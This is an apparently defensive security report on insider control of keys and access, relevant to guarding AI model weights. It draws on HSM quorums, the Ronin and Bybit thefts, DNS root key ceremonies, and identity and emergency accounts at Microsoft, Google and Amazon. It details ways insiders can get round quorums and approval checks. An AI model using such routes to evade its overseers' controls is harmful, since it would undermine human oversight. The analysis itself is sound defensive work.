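An HSM can break, so its owner needs to copy its keys to another one, a process Thales calls cloning. The keys travel encrypted, and only between HSMs or partitions that share a "cloning domain", a secret stored on red USB keys. Making or restoring a backup requires both the crypto officer's key and the domain key.

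Whoever controls both the crypto officer's login and the red domain key can copy the protected keys into a second HSM, which has its own officers and may require only one of them to approve an action. A developer may split the login among seven people but leave the domain key whole, in one manager's drawer. That manager still can't make a backup alone, but using the domain key no longer requires a quorum. Newer Thales firmware lets a partition belong to three domains at once, which helps owners migrate their keys but also lets anyone who can add a domain choose new destinations for them.

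Stealing an HSM is less useful to an attacker if the login secrets are kept elsewhere. Thales says that a well-equipped laboratory might breach a stolen HSM's physical defences, but that the thief could not decipher any extracted data without the password or USB keys. It tells customers never to let an attacker have unsupervised access to both the device and the login secrets. So the people who look after the machine room should not also look after the USB keys.

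According to Thales' *Comparing Zeroize, Decommission, Re-image, and Factory Reset*, pressing a button on the back of the appliance deletes every partition and its contents, as do too many failed logins as the HSM security officer. An appliance administrator can reach that login, and so can probably erase the keys without belonging to any quorum. A full factory reset requires a serial console, according to Thales' *Resetting the Luna Network HSM 7 to Factory Condition*, so it normally needs someone with a direct connection to the machine.

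Resetting an HSM erases its keys, so it doesn't help someone who wants to obtain them. But if the HSM held a developer's only decryption key, the developer would lose access to its own encrypted weights, and an attacker could threaten to do this. Backups reduce the danger, but each one gives its custodians some of the powers just described.

Firmware is the program inside the device that enforces all these rules. To update it on a Luna HSM, someone logs in as both appliance administrator and HSM security officer, and a separately downloaded package needs an authentication code from Thales. Entrust's *Upgrading firmware*, a guide to a competing product, describes firmware files that the maker has signed and encrypted. The owner's staff can't install a version they wrote themselves to skip the quorum. The manufacturer could write one, though, and an honest security officer might install it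 as a routine update. Instead of trusting its own administrators, the owner now trusts the people who control the manufacturer's signing key. This is probably a good trade for most companies, but it may not be for one worried about the government of the country where the manufacturer is based.

Thales also sells an option that lets customers run their own code inside the HSM. Even a factory reset cannot fully reverse enabling it. Enabling it destroys all the partitions and keys already there, and keys cannot be cloned from a standard partition into one that allows custom code, so the security officer can change the rules for future keys without gaining a way to read existing ones. For one of its services, Apple went further and destroyed the cards that would have let anyone change the HSMs' software.

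### Theft and lock-out

A larger threshold makes theft harder but ordinary use less reliable. Suppose each of seven holders independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier example, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed. The table compares the probability that enough holders are corrupt to steal the key with the probability that too few are available to use it.

| Rule | Theft | Lock-out |
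|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 7-of-7 | less than one in a billion | 52% |

Under a 3-of-7 rule, the key becomes unusable only when at least five of the seven holders are absent, but under a 5-of-7 rule three absences are enough. Shamir suggested setting the total number of shares to n = 2k − 1, where k is the threshold, so seven holders would have a threshold of four. The key then survives the loss of any three shares, and a thief with any three learns nothing about it. This is a sensible default when theft and loss are about equally bad. The organisations that run the DNS root, the top of the internet's naming system, use 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 rules for different tasks.

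A 2.6% chance of lock-out is tolerable if it means waiting until next week for someone to return from holiday, but permanent losses accumulate. If each share has a 2% chance of disappearing every year and nobody replaces it, it has about an 18% chance of being gone after ten years. The probability that the group can no longer act is then about 12% with a 5-of-7 rule, against 0.3% with 3-of-7. High thresholds therefore need regular maintenance, and the person who runs the replacement procedure has to be counted among those who hold power.

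Corrupt holders can also refuse to act. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three holders can block the other four. The chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.4%, the same as the theft risk under a 3-of-7 rule. Shamir considered this blocking power useful because it lets a large enough minority veto a decision. It is less welcome when the decision is to shut down a model or revoke a stolen permission.

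Organisations that fear lock-out tend to add a way around the quorum. On the Thales HSM, for example, losing the crypto officer's secret can make a partition's contents unrecoverable unless the reset policy is on. Turning the policy on lets the partition security officer restore access, but also lets that officer take it. If the crypto officer role needs five holders and the partition security officer is one person, that one person is again enough to gain access.

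### Two quorums that failed

Quorums at cryptocurrency companies face unusually strong attacks, because whoever controls enough keys can take the money within minutes. Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin's "bridge" held users' money on another blockchain, Ethereum. Nine servers called validators guarded the bridge, and as Fortune (2022) reported, five had to approve any withdrawal. In March 2022 thieves obtained five approvals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of the digital dollar USDC. The stolen money was worth about $600 million, according to The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization' after $600 million Ronin hack* (2022).

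Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, ran another. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis needed help with a surge in users, Axie DAO gave it permission to sign transactions on its behalf. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore get five approvals, which was enough to meet the quorum. The thieves reached those systems through one compromised employee.

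Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. In a later update to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company said the root cause was the small number of validators. This seems at best half right, because it also matters who runs them. Nine validators run by nine unconnected organisations would have been much harder for an attacker to control. A hundred would be no safer if one company ran fifty-one of them and a majority could approve withdrawals.

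On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis announced that it had raised the threshold from five to eight. The higher threshold would have stopped these thieves, but it also makes lockouts more likely. Ronin explained that Sky Mavis originally chose five because some validators fell behind the others. If each of nine validators is independently unavailable 10% of the time, an 8-of-9 rule locks everyone out about 23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for 5-of-9. A company that can raise a threshold within a day may be able to lower it as quickly, in which case the threshold restrains outsiders more than it restrains the company.

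Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion to thieves in February 2025 even though several people each signed the transaction. Their screens showed a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction replaced the program that governed one wallet and gave the thieves control of it. The signers were relying on a web page supplied by another company, Safe, and the thieves had used the computer of one of Safe's developers to gain access to alter it.

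Bybit's signers relied on a page that a supplier controlled, so adding more signers who read the same page would probably not have helped much. They signed a change to the wallet's rules rather than a payment, so one mistaken approval was enough to lose everything in it.

HSM custodians face a similar problem. The Thales reader has its own screen and a direct connection to the HSM, so a compromised workstation can't easily record the login. But the reader's screen guides the key holders only through the login. Once enough of them have inserted their keys, control returns to the command line, where one person types the instructions. Two colleagues who helped open a session for a firmware update have no further part in it unless they stay and understand what they see.

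The same applies when two people use a web browser to approve copying model weights. If the access team controls the page, it can change the request description that both approvers read. A developer could reduce this risk by having each approver check the exact file, destination and expiry time on a separate device whose software a different team maintains. That takes longer than clicking a button, and some approvers will stop checking unless the procedure requires them to enter something that appears only on that device.

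## Who holds power over the DNS root key?

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers in charge of .com, .org, .jp and every other ending. The root key signs a short list of other keys, and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs the zone every day with a key from that list. Anyone who could secretly use the root key could sign a list of false keys, and a computer that received forged root data signed with one of those keys would accept it as genuine.

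ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key under contract with ICANN and publishes the rules for using it under the name IANA, the service PTI provides. Few organisations disclose as much about who can use an important key and who can change the rules for using it.

### A signing ceremony

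About four times a year, a group meets at one of two secure facilities, in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia, to sign the next quarter's keys. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes an innermost room with two safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs that contain the root key. It also holds a laptop whose operating system is on a DVD, so nobody can alter the system between ceremonies, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The credentials safe holds safe deposit boxes, and each box contains a tamper-evident bag of smart cards that help to activate an HSM. Different employees know the combinations of the two safes, and nobody may serve as controller of both.

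Each deposit box needs two keys. The ceremony administrator, an employee, has a guard key that fits every box. The second key belongs to a Crypto Officer, who takes it home between ceremonies. Here, "Crypto Officer" means a volunteer from the internet's technical community, whereas on the Thales HSM described earlier it is the name of a login. Crypto Officers aren't contractually obliged to attend, and they need an escort everywhere in the building. The administrator can't enter the ceremony room alone either and must go in with an internal witness, who is another trained employee.

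IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists a minimum of about thirteen attendees. Eight are staff, and the outsiders are three Crypto Officers, an auditor and a representative of Verisign.

On the day, the administrator follows a script that PTI's staff prepared. The controllers open the safes, the officers and the administrator open the deposit boxes together, and three officers' cards activate an HSM. Verisign has already sent a file with the keys it wants signed. A Verisign employee the participants know can read out the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the people in the room can check their own copy against it. The HSM then signs nine sets of keys, which together cover the quarter, and the administrator switches it off. The internal witness records every departure from the script.

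Much of this happens in public. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invited a small number of observers to attend in person and everyone else to watch a live broadcast. After the February 2026 ceremony, PTI posted the annotated script, footage from three cameras, logs from the laptop and the HSM, and a copy of the laptop's operating system on the page for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026). Outside programmers can therefore examine the software that the officers had to trust, except for the program inside the HSM. IANA (2026) also reported a sixteenth consecutive outside audit without exceptions. That is good evidence that staff follow the rules, but this kind of audit does not assess whether the right people have the power to change them.

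### The rules of October 2025

Under IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating an HSM that holds the root key requires three of seven Crypto Officers. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each facility has its own seven officers, and nobody may serve at both. Enough officers must also stay in the room while the HSM is active, which avoids the gap left by the "activation" feature on Thales HSMs.

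A separate group of seven volunteers guards against the loss of the HSMs. Each keeps a share of a key that protects the backups, in a bank deposit box or similar place, and proves once a year that the share still exists. Staff need five of the seven shares to load a backup into a new HSM that lacks this key. The backups stay in the facilities' equipment safes, so five dishonest share holders could not use them without inside help.

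The PIN on the smart cards provides no protection, because the policy requires the same PIN on every card and prints it in full. Sharing a PIN has some justification, since a volunteer who uses a card once or twice a year could easily forget a private one, but it means that anyone holding a card can use it. The cards stay in ICANN's building. A Crypto Officer takes home only a metal key to a box, and the box can be opened without it.

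### Who can change the rules?

A committee called the Policy Management Authority approves every change to the policy and every deviation from it. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025), the committee's voting members are the chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN offices, or people they designate. The chair alone decides when to call a vote. A decision needs 75% of the votes, or six of eight, and if anyone votes against, the committee must discuss the matter further before deciding. Amendments take effect as soon as the committee publishes them.

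No Crypto Officer, share holder or Verisign employee has a vote, so six people from ICANN and PTI could change the rule that three outsiders must be present. They also control the charter that sets their own voting rules. In practice they consult widely, though commenters can't block a decision. For example, ICANN invited public comment on a planned change to the type of cryptography the root key uses, and summarised the twelve submissions it received in *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

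ICANN's management and board rank above the committee. If PTI had to give up the key, ICANN would authorise the successor under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025).

Staff can also proceed without the Crypto Officers under the existing rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the case where the officers are unavailable and the current signatures are about to expire. If time permits, the officers send in their keys. Otherwise, staff film themselves drilling the deposit boxes open. Staff must tell the officers about the ceremony in advance but do not need their consent. If neither facility is accessible, staff can generate a temporary root key in another HSM elsewhere and publish it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the committee decides whether a situation is serious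 enough for these measures.

This is how the main routes compare.

| Route | Who has to act | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ceremony | Administrator, internal witness, two safe controllers, three Crypto Officers | 3 |
| Ceremony with the officers unavailable | The same four employees, after the committee agrees that it is an emergency | None |
| Loading a backup into a new HSM that lacks the backup key | Staff with access to the backup, five share holders | At least 5 |
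| Creating a temporary root key | PTI staff with another HSM | None to create it, but others must choose to trust it |
| Changing the rules | Six of eight committee members | None |

The four employees in the second row are probably the smallest group that could use the root key. The rules require the committee's agreement, but no lock depends on it. Four dishonest employees would, however, leave behind drilled boxes, torn bags and camera footage. Using the key unnoticed would take more people, probably including a system administrator, who has the codes for the door and alarm systems. The group would also have to explain the damage when a Crypto Officer arrived a few months later and found that their key no longer fit.

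Kim Davies (2020), PTI's president, wrote in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design is primarily meant to prevent undetected access, because PTI can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. By that standard, boxes that can be drilled open are acceptable. The Crypto Officers' three-of-seven quorum is then a weaker barrier than it sounds, and their main power is to notice and object publicly.

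The US government once considered giving outsiders more than this. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 consultation, splits the job of operating the key among several organisations, each holding a share of the key. Under that design, one organisation's employees could not have stood in for the others by opening a box. The government didn't adopt the idea, and having one operator was certainly simpler.

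### Who decides which key to trust?

Control of the root key is useful only if other people's computers trust that key. Internet providers, companies and universities run resolvers, servers that look up names for their users. A resolver that checks signatures uses a key in its own configuration to check the root's signature. It gets that key from the resolver software or an update, from its administrator, or by learning it automatically. IANA can encourage software vendors to distribute a new root key but cannot make them do so.

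The automatic method gives much of this power back to whoever controls the current key. When a resolver sees and validates a new key in the root zone, it starts a timer and trusts the key after 30 days (Wessels and Arends, 2026). The delay gives everyone time to notice a key that should not be there, much like the waiting period discussed earlier for changes to access rules.

If PTI lost the current key altogether, the automatic method would stop working, because PTI would have no trusted key to sign the replacement. PTI could still publish a new key within 48 hours, but resolver operators would have to add it by hand. Resolvers without the new key would fail once the old signatures expired.

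Resolver operators and software developers unintentionally delayed ICANN's first change of root key, which was planned for October 2017. In the months before, noisy data from resolvers suggested that some still had only the old key, so ICANN postponed the change by a year. It used some of that time to contact developers who had neglected to add the new key to their software. No event has yet tested whether vendors would deliberately refuse a key, for instance because staff had bypassed the Crypto Officers. They would have to act together, and most of them have probably never watched a ceremony.

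### The tests of 2020

In ten years of ceremonies, PTI had solved every problem the same day. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff began replacing the locks on the two safes because the manufacturer was retiring the model. They replaced the first lock successfully but could not open the second safe, even though its display indicated that the combination was correct.

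A locksmith drilled the safe open. One of the Crypto Officers present wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days. Davies put the drilling at about 20 hours and said the safe's defences against burglars had made it harder. Three officers, just enough for a quorum, were able to change their flights, and the ceremony took place that Saturday evening. The signatures were not needed until April, so nobody outside noticed any effect.

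The cause was a faulty lock, and nobody had abused any power. But the episode gives a rough measure of how well the safe protects against people who are allowed in the room, since a locksmith working with permission needed two noisy days to open it. The quorum also had little slack, because the work had to finish before the officers flew home.

The pandemic made it hard to assemble a quorum for the next ceremony, due on 23 April 2020 in Culpeper, because the officers would have had to fly in. In late March, Davies told a mailing list for DNS operators that PTI was concentrating on a plan for a ceremony with about six staff and no officers. Staff would use three officers' cards, which they would get either by having the officers send their keys or by drilling the boxes.

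One subscriber, Myasoedov (2020), replied that using the credentials without the officers present "will shatter confidence in TCR model". TCR stands for "trusted community representative", the general term for the Crypto Officers and share holders. The objection has some force, because if staff can use the cards whenever the officers are absent, the officers are necessary only as long as staff choose to wait for them.

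ICANN answered that it had to keep volunteers and employees safe while running a service on which everyone relies. It had considered a different place and a later date. Having volunteers spread around the world normally reduces the risk, but in this case it was the main obstacle. Without new signatures by July, resolvers that check signatures would have begun to fail. One of the last resorts Davies listed was to stop signing the root zone, which would have removed the protection for everyone.

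Davies (2020), in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, reported that PTI revised its practice statement and that four officers each sent their credentials to a different employee in the Los Angeles area, who acted as their surrogate. Nobody drilled the boxes. The ceremony moved to El Segundo, where seven people attended in person, all from ICANN or PTI. The officers followed on a private video call in which they could interrupt, and the public watched a live stream. ICANN's board had approved the plan.

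The group signed nine months of keys instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again before February 2021. PTI held the signatures for later in the year and released them to Verisign every three months. This reduced the number of emergency ceremonies, but staff also had to guard the unreleased signatures.

The four officers' consent is an important difference from the plan Myasoedov criticised, because each could have refused to send a key. But it was a limited safeguard, since PTI had already named drilling as the alternative. Wessels and Arends report that in-person ceremonies did not return to normal until 2022, so remote attendance continued for well over a year after the first emergency. Sending in keys ahead of time is now part of the written disaster recovery procedure.

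There is no sign that anyone misused the root key in this period, and ICANN explained its decisions before and after making them. A less open organisation could have made the same substitution without telling anybody. Like ICANN, it would have needed physical possession of the cards and control over the rules on when to use them.

### When the supplier stopped making the HSM

In April 2023, PTI learned that the maker of its HSMs, the Keyper line, would stop producing them and had no successor product, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023). PTI depended on this company, which had no vote on the committee and no role at the ceremony. PTI had chosen the devices partly because no other viable product met the highest level of the US government's security standard at the time. The devices also had no function for moving a private key into another manufacturer's device, a restriction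 that keeps thieves from copying the key but also kept its owner from taking it to a new supplier.

PTI was about to create a new root key for use from roughly 2025 to 2029, and it did so two weeks later. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* reported that by July PTI had bought spare hardware security modules (HSMs) and was talking to other manufacturers. But a key created in the old HSMs would still be in use after the manufacturer stopped supporting them, so PTI abandoned the new key before using it to sign anything.

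The replacement was Thales's line of Luna HSMs. In March 2024, the committee amended its policy to cover them, and in April PTI generated another root key. The old policy required level 4 certification, the highest. The amended policy also accepts level 3 under a newer version of the standard, including for a device still under review. The administrators clearly changed a security rule to fit what they could buy, though this may well have been reasonable, since the old product had no successor and the two versions of the standard are not directly comparable.

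Verisign had used the same manufacturer for the key it uses to sign the root zone every day. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) named the company as Ultra Intelligence & Communications and announced that Verisign was also to switch to Thales, from July 2025. The two organisations are meant to be separate parties in managing the root, but they shared an HSM supplier before the change and still share one now.

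PTI published the new key in the root zone in January 2025, and most resolvers that report their trusted keys had accepted it within a month. The new key replaced the old one, which had been signing for eight years, on 11 October 2026. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, ICANN reported that the change had gone to plan and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems.

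Moving the whole internet's trust to a key in different hardware took about three and a half years from the manufacturer's announcement, even with a cooperative supplier and no emergency. A company that controls its own servers could do it much faster, provided it had planned for its HSM supplier leaving the market.

### What carries over to a company?

The root key is an easy case in one respect, because people need it only a few times a year. PTI can ask for 30 days' notice and spend most of a day on a ceremony. An AI developer can't do this each time an engineer needs access to the model weights. It could require similar notice and ceremony for changes to the access rules, such as a new threshold or a new list of approvers, since those should be rare.

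Several of PTI's arrangements would work in any company and cost little. One employee controls the device and another controls the credentials that activate it. A witness writes down each departure from the script. The organisation that asks for a signature confirms the contents through a separate channel, a kind of check that Bybit's signers lacked.

An AI developer would find the ceremony's publicity harder to copy. The ceremony produces signatures that everyone is supposed to see, so PTI can broadcast nearly all of it without revealing a secret. A recording of an AI developer's administrators at work might reveal unreleased models and the layout of its defences. The developer could invite an auditor or a few outside witnesses under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust their account instead of checking the footage.

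PTI's emphasis on detection applies only partly to an AI developer. A tamper-evident bag is a good safeguard for a key that signs access permissions, because a developer that discovers the theft can replace the key and reject everything it signed. The bag would do little to protect model weights, since replacing a key has no effect on a copy that has already been taken.

A company also has no equivalent of the resolver operators. Its servers trust whichever keys its administrators install, and no outside software vendor has to agree. If it gave three outsiders keys to boxes in its own vault, they would be in the same position as the Crypto Officers in April 2020, but without the public watching. To have a real veto, the outsiders would have to hold the credentials, not just keys to boxes, somewhere the company can't reach, and the company would have to be unable to issue new ones without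 them. It would then have to accept the risk of needing all three when they are ill, abroad or unwilling to help.

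## Who controls the identity system and the code that enforces access?

A company's internal systems normally rely mostly on one service, the identity provider, to establish who users are. When an approver logs in to approve a copy of the model weights, the approval software acts on a signed message from the identity provider that names the approver. The software has no other way to identify the person at the keyboard.

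*SEC02-BP04 Rely on a centralized identity provider*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends managing staff accounts in one place, so that an employee who leaves loses access to every connected system at once. AWS also advises automating this, for instance by connecting the identity provider to the personnel system. A clerk who edits personnel records may then be able to create or delete accounts without holding an administrator's title.

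### What an identity administrator can do

An identity administrator who resets two approvers' logins can supply both approvals herself. She can also change which service checks the logins.

Her power over groups is less obvious. Access rules usually name groups, because lists of individual people go out of date. If members of a group called "weights-approvers" may approve a copy, adding an account to that group changes who may approve without changing the rule. A reviewer who compares the rule with last month's version will find no difference.

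Help-desk staff hold part of this power because they routinely reset logins for people who lose their phones or forget their passwords. An employee who can reset other people's logins has, in effect, the access of all those people. Identity systems therefore usually stop junior help-desk staff from resetting administrators' logins. But someone who approves copies of the model weights may count as an ordinary user, in which case the help desk could reset her login unless the developer gives her account special protection. Automatic account recovery has the same weakness. If an employee can recover an account with a code sent to a phone, anyone who controls that phone can take over the account.

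The highest role in Microsoft's Entra, the identity provider that OpenAI named in 2024, is Global Administrator. An Amazon cloud account has a root user, which by default has full access to everything in the account, according to AWS's *Security control recommendations for managing identity and access*. A careful company rarely uses either. But if one person can log in with either one, that person alone is probably a sufficient group for anything that relies on it.

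### Accounts for emergencies

Strict control of the top-level accounts creates the risk that nobody can get in. Microsoft lists several ways this can happen. For example, a phone network failure can keep administrators from receiving the codes they need, or the last Global Administrator can leave and someone can disable the account. Office 365 for IT Pros (2022), a publication for people who run Microsoft's services, describes a November 2018 outage of Microsoft's own service for checking a second proof of identity.

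One lockout on Microsoft's list can happen without an outage. It occurs when a company removes standing access from all its top administrators, so that each has to request the role when they need it, and requires approval for every request but names no approvers. By default, only top administrators who are active at that moment can then approve requests, and since none are active, no one can get the role.

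Microsoft recommends keeping two or more emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role permanently active. The accounts normally don't belong to a named person. Their credentials, preferably physical security keys or something similar, go into fireproof safes in separate places. The login method should differ from the one ordinary administrators use, so that a single failure doesn't disable both methods. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days and change a safe's combination when someone who has access to it leaves. Every login should trigger an alert to other administrators and then a review of what the person did.

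These accounts are exempt from most of the rules that apply to other administrators. Microsoft tells customers to exclude them from policies that can block a login, because such a policy might fail in the emergency the account exists for. The software therefore lets one person use the account alone, so any requirement for a second person has to come from the way access to the safe is controlled. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for dual-control procedures for the credentials. For example, one employee might know the combination while another holds the key to the room.

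A shared account also makes it harder to tell who acted, because the login record shows only the account. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative. They improve accountability and let administrators work from elsewhere, but each holder then controls a Global Administrator account alone.

The alert in Microsoft's example comes from a search of the login records, which runs at an interval the customer chooses. If the interval is fifteen minutes, a dishonest holder could have that long before anyone finds out, which is enough time to reset several approvers' logins but probably not to copy a large model.

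### Access for an afternoon

Large technology companies try to keep standing access rare by granting sensitive permissions for a few hours at a time. If an engineer needs access to the weights twice a month for four hours each time, she has it for 96 hours a year, or about 1% of the time. A thief who steals her login usually won't be able to reach the weights with it. But the thief can still request access in her name, so temporary access works much better when someone else has to approve it.

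*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, outlines a scheme in which nobody has permanent access to a company's most sensitive data. It recommends multi-party authorisation, in which two or more people must authorise an action, preferably a narrow one. Someone who approves a colleague's request to restart one program knows what she is allowing, but if she lets him join a powerful group for the afternoon, she has approved whatever he does with that group's access.

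Barrett and colleagues warn that this can fail because an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or a person standing over the desk. If nobody is free to refuse, they write, "the system is of little value". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. Referring a request afterwards does little to protect model weights, since the copy already exists, so a developer would want the security team to see those requests before access is granted.

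The approvers' computers are another weak point. If everyone uses the same centrally managed workstations, an attacker who takes over one may be able to take over several, and the administrators who manage them already have that ability. For very risky operations, Google makes the requester confirm on a separate, hardened phone. This stops an attacker who controls only the workstation, but not a dishonest employee, because the same employee confirms the request on both devices.

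Google also has emergency access that bypasses the authorisation system. Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting it to site reliability engineers, the staff who keep services running. For the system that checks users and devices on Google's network, they would allow it only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. They acknowledge that this makes a design meant to ignore people's location depend on it. The compromise is reasonable because a remote attacker can't physically enter the room.

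Peers then review each use of emergency access, often at a weekly team meeting. A teammate is more likely than a distant auditor to notice that a colleague keeps opening something they don't need, but teammates may also be friends or report to the same manager. Google also has a central team look for patterns that no single team would see. Even a diligent reviewer may have little to examine, because when an emergency session gives someone unrestricted commands on a machine, the log may record only that the session took place.

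### Rules kept as reviewed code

Google separates its access rules from the programs that apply them. To check whether a person may do something, a program calls shared software that looks up the answer in a policy file. Requiring a second approver for an action therefore takes one configuration change, and removing the requirement presumably does too. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues expect the policy to be among a company's most security-sensitive configuration.

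Keeping such files in the same store as the company's code gives every change an author, a date and, if the company requires one, a reviewer. But review protects the policy only if the running system rejects unreviewed changes. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company enforces this on Borg, the system that runs its software across its data centres. Google (2019) first released the paper to explain how it limits insider risk, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) say the company still uses the method.

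To change a program, an engineer submits new source code. At least one other engineer has to review it, and the system's owners have to approve it. An isolated build service turns the source into a runnable program and signs a certificate recording what went into it. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks the certificate against the policy for that service. Only a program that passes gets the cryptographic credentials it needs to read the service's data. An engineer can build an unapproved version on her own laptop, but under the default policy Borg won't run it as that service.

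The policy for each service is also code, so changing it requires review as well. Two people, an author and a reviewer, are enough to make a change this way, and they may sit next to each other and have the same boss. Someone must still control the system that enforces review, but Google has raised the minimum number of people needed to change the rules by ordinary means from one, where many companies leave it, to two.

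At Google, services without sensitive data can have looser policies, and in rare cases a service with an approved exception can turn the check off entirely. In an emergency, a developer can override the check by setting a flag and writing a justification. The system then keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the service's owners and a central security team. Google's description mentions no second approver for this override. If there is none, one developer with the right to deploy a service can run unreviewed code on it, although others would be notified. That may be acceptable for a mail service, where an hour's misuse does limited damage, but it is much less acceptable for a server that holds model weights.

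Google also acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and uses other controls for it. At an AI developer, that exception could cover much of the work. But researchers wouldn't need the exception for the approval software, which changes slowly, so a developer could require full review for that software and review experiments less strictly.

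Google uses strict automated requirements and additional manual controls to protect the software that performs the check. It gives no further detail in the paper, so an outsider can't tell how many people could weaken that software.

### An approval team that guards itself

Amazon offers quorum approval as a cloud service. As AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025) describes it, a customer names a team of 3 to 20 approvers and sets how many must approve a request, with a minimum of two. A request expires after 24 hours, and an approver who doesn't answer counts as having refused.

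Once every member has accepted the invitation, the service requires the team's approval to change its membership or threshold, or to delete the team. This puts into practice the self-governing quorum described earlier. The administrator who set up the team can only request these changes, or cancel a pending change before the team has approved it.

However, the approvers log in through an identity service, and its administrator could reset their passwords and vote in their names. AWS strongly recommends connecting a separate identity provider, so that the person who administers the approval service's logins doesn't also control the approvers' credentials. In February, AWS (2026) began emailing a six-digit code to an approver's registered address before each vote, citing the risk that identity administrators could impersonate approvers. The code helps only if those administrators can't also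 read the approvers' email or change the registered address.

Customers can undo this separation. AWS supplies a ready-made set of permissions, MultiPartyApprovalFullAccess, that lets someone manage both the approval teams and the identity sources behind them. This is convenient for a small company, but it gives one person both of the powers that AWS advises keeping separate.

If too few approvers remain to reach the threshold, the team can't repair itself. The customer sends AWS Support a new list of approvers and a statement of the business impact, and AWS decides whether to help. AWS follows the same procedure if someone deletes the identity service the team depends on, except that the new team may not include the previous approvers. An administrator who can delete the identity service can therefore disable the quorum alone, but to take it over, she would also need AWS Support to accept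 her replacement approvers. The quorum's security thus depends partly on Amazon's support staff, whom the customer can't choose.

According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, the multi-party approval service covers only a short, fixed list of operations, mainly access to certain backup vaults and changes to the root certificates for payment keys. An AI developer could use it to guard backups of its weights in such a vault, but would need something else to protect the copies in daily use.

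The table compares who holds power in the three companies' systems.

| System | Who can change the approvers? | Who controls the rules? | Who can use the emergency route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's production software | Probably the code's owners, through a reviewed change | An author and at least one reviewer | A developer who may deploy the service, with notice to two teams |
| Amazon's multi-party approval | A quorum of the current approvers | Amazon, which writes the software | A customer whose case AWS Support accepts |
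| Microsoft Entra | The top-level administrators | The top-level administrators, within what Microsoft's software allows | Whoever can open the safe and use the credentials |

Of these arrangements, Amazon's gives the strongest protection against a customer's own administrators because another company performs the last step, but it covers the fewest actions.

### Childs and Snowden

Terry Childs was the engineer who ran a fibre network connecting San Francisco's city offices. In July 2008, he refused to give his superiors the administrator passwords, which nobody else had. The network kept working, but the city couldn't change it. The police arrested him, and he spent more than a week in jail before giving the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. A jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

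The city owned the equipment and employed Childs, but it didn't control the network that week. Dismissing an administrator removes his power only if somebody else can close his accounts. An emergency account, with its login kept in a safe, might have let the city regain control in an afternoon, provided Childs couldn't have disabled it first. A sole administrator at an AI developer could similarly lock the company out of its own systems, including whatever it would use to stop a model, even if copying the weights required two people.

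Edward Snowden worked for contractors to the US National Security Agency (NSA), at times as a systems administrator, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Administrators of file systems can often open files that have nothing to do with their work. By using contractors as administrators, the NSA had given some of this access to people outside its own staff.

Within weeks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for systems administrators. He later said the agency would cut their number by about 90%. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed part of the programme in 2016 and found it incomplete. The NSA had at least partly introduced two-person controls for data centres and machine rooms, but it had not consistently secured the server racks inside them or effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

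The failure to cut the number of administrators matters because a two-person rule gets weaker as more people qualify. Suppose an agency has 1,000 administrators and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two are corrupt is about 26%. With 100 administrators, it is about 0.5%. Both figures leave out the difficulty of finding an accomplice, but cutting the number of administrators is worth the trouble even with a two-person rule in place.

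### The stolen Microsoft key

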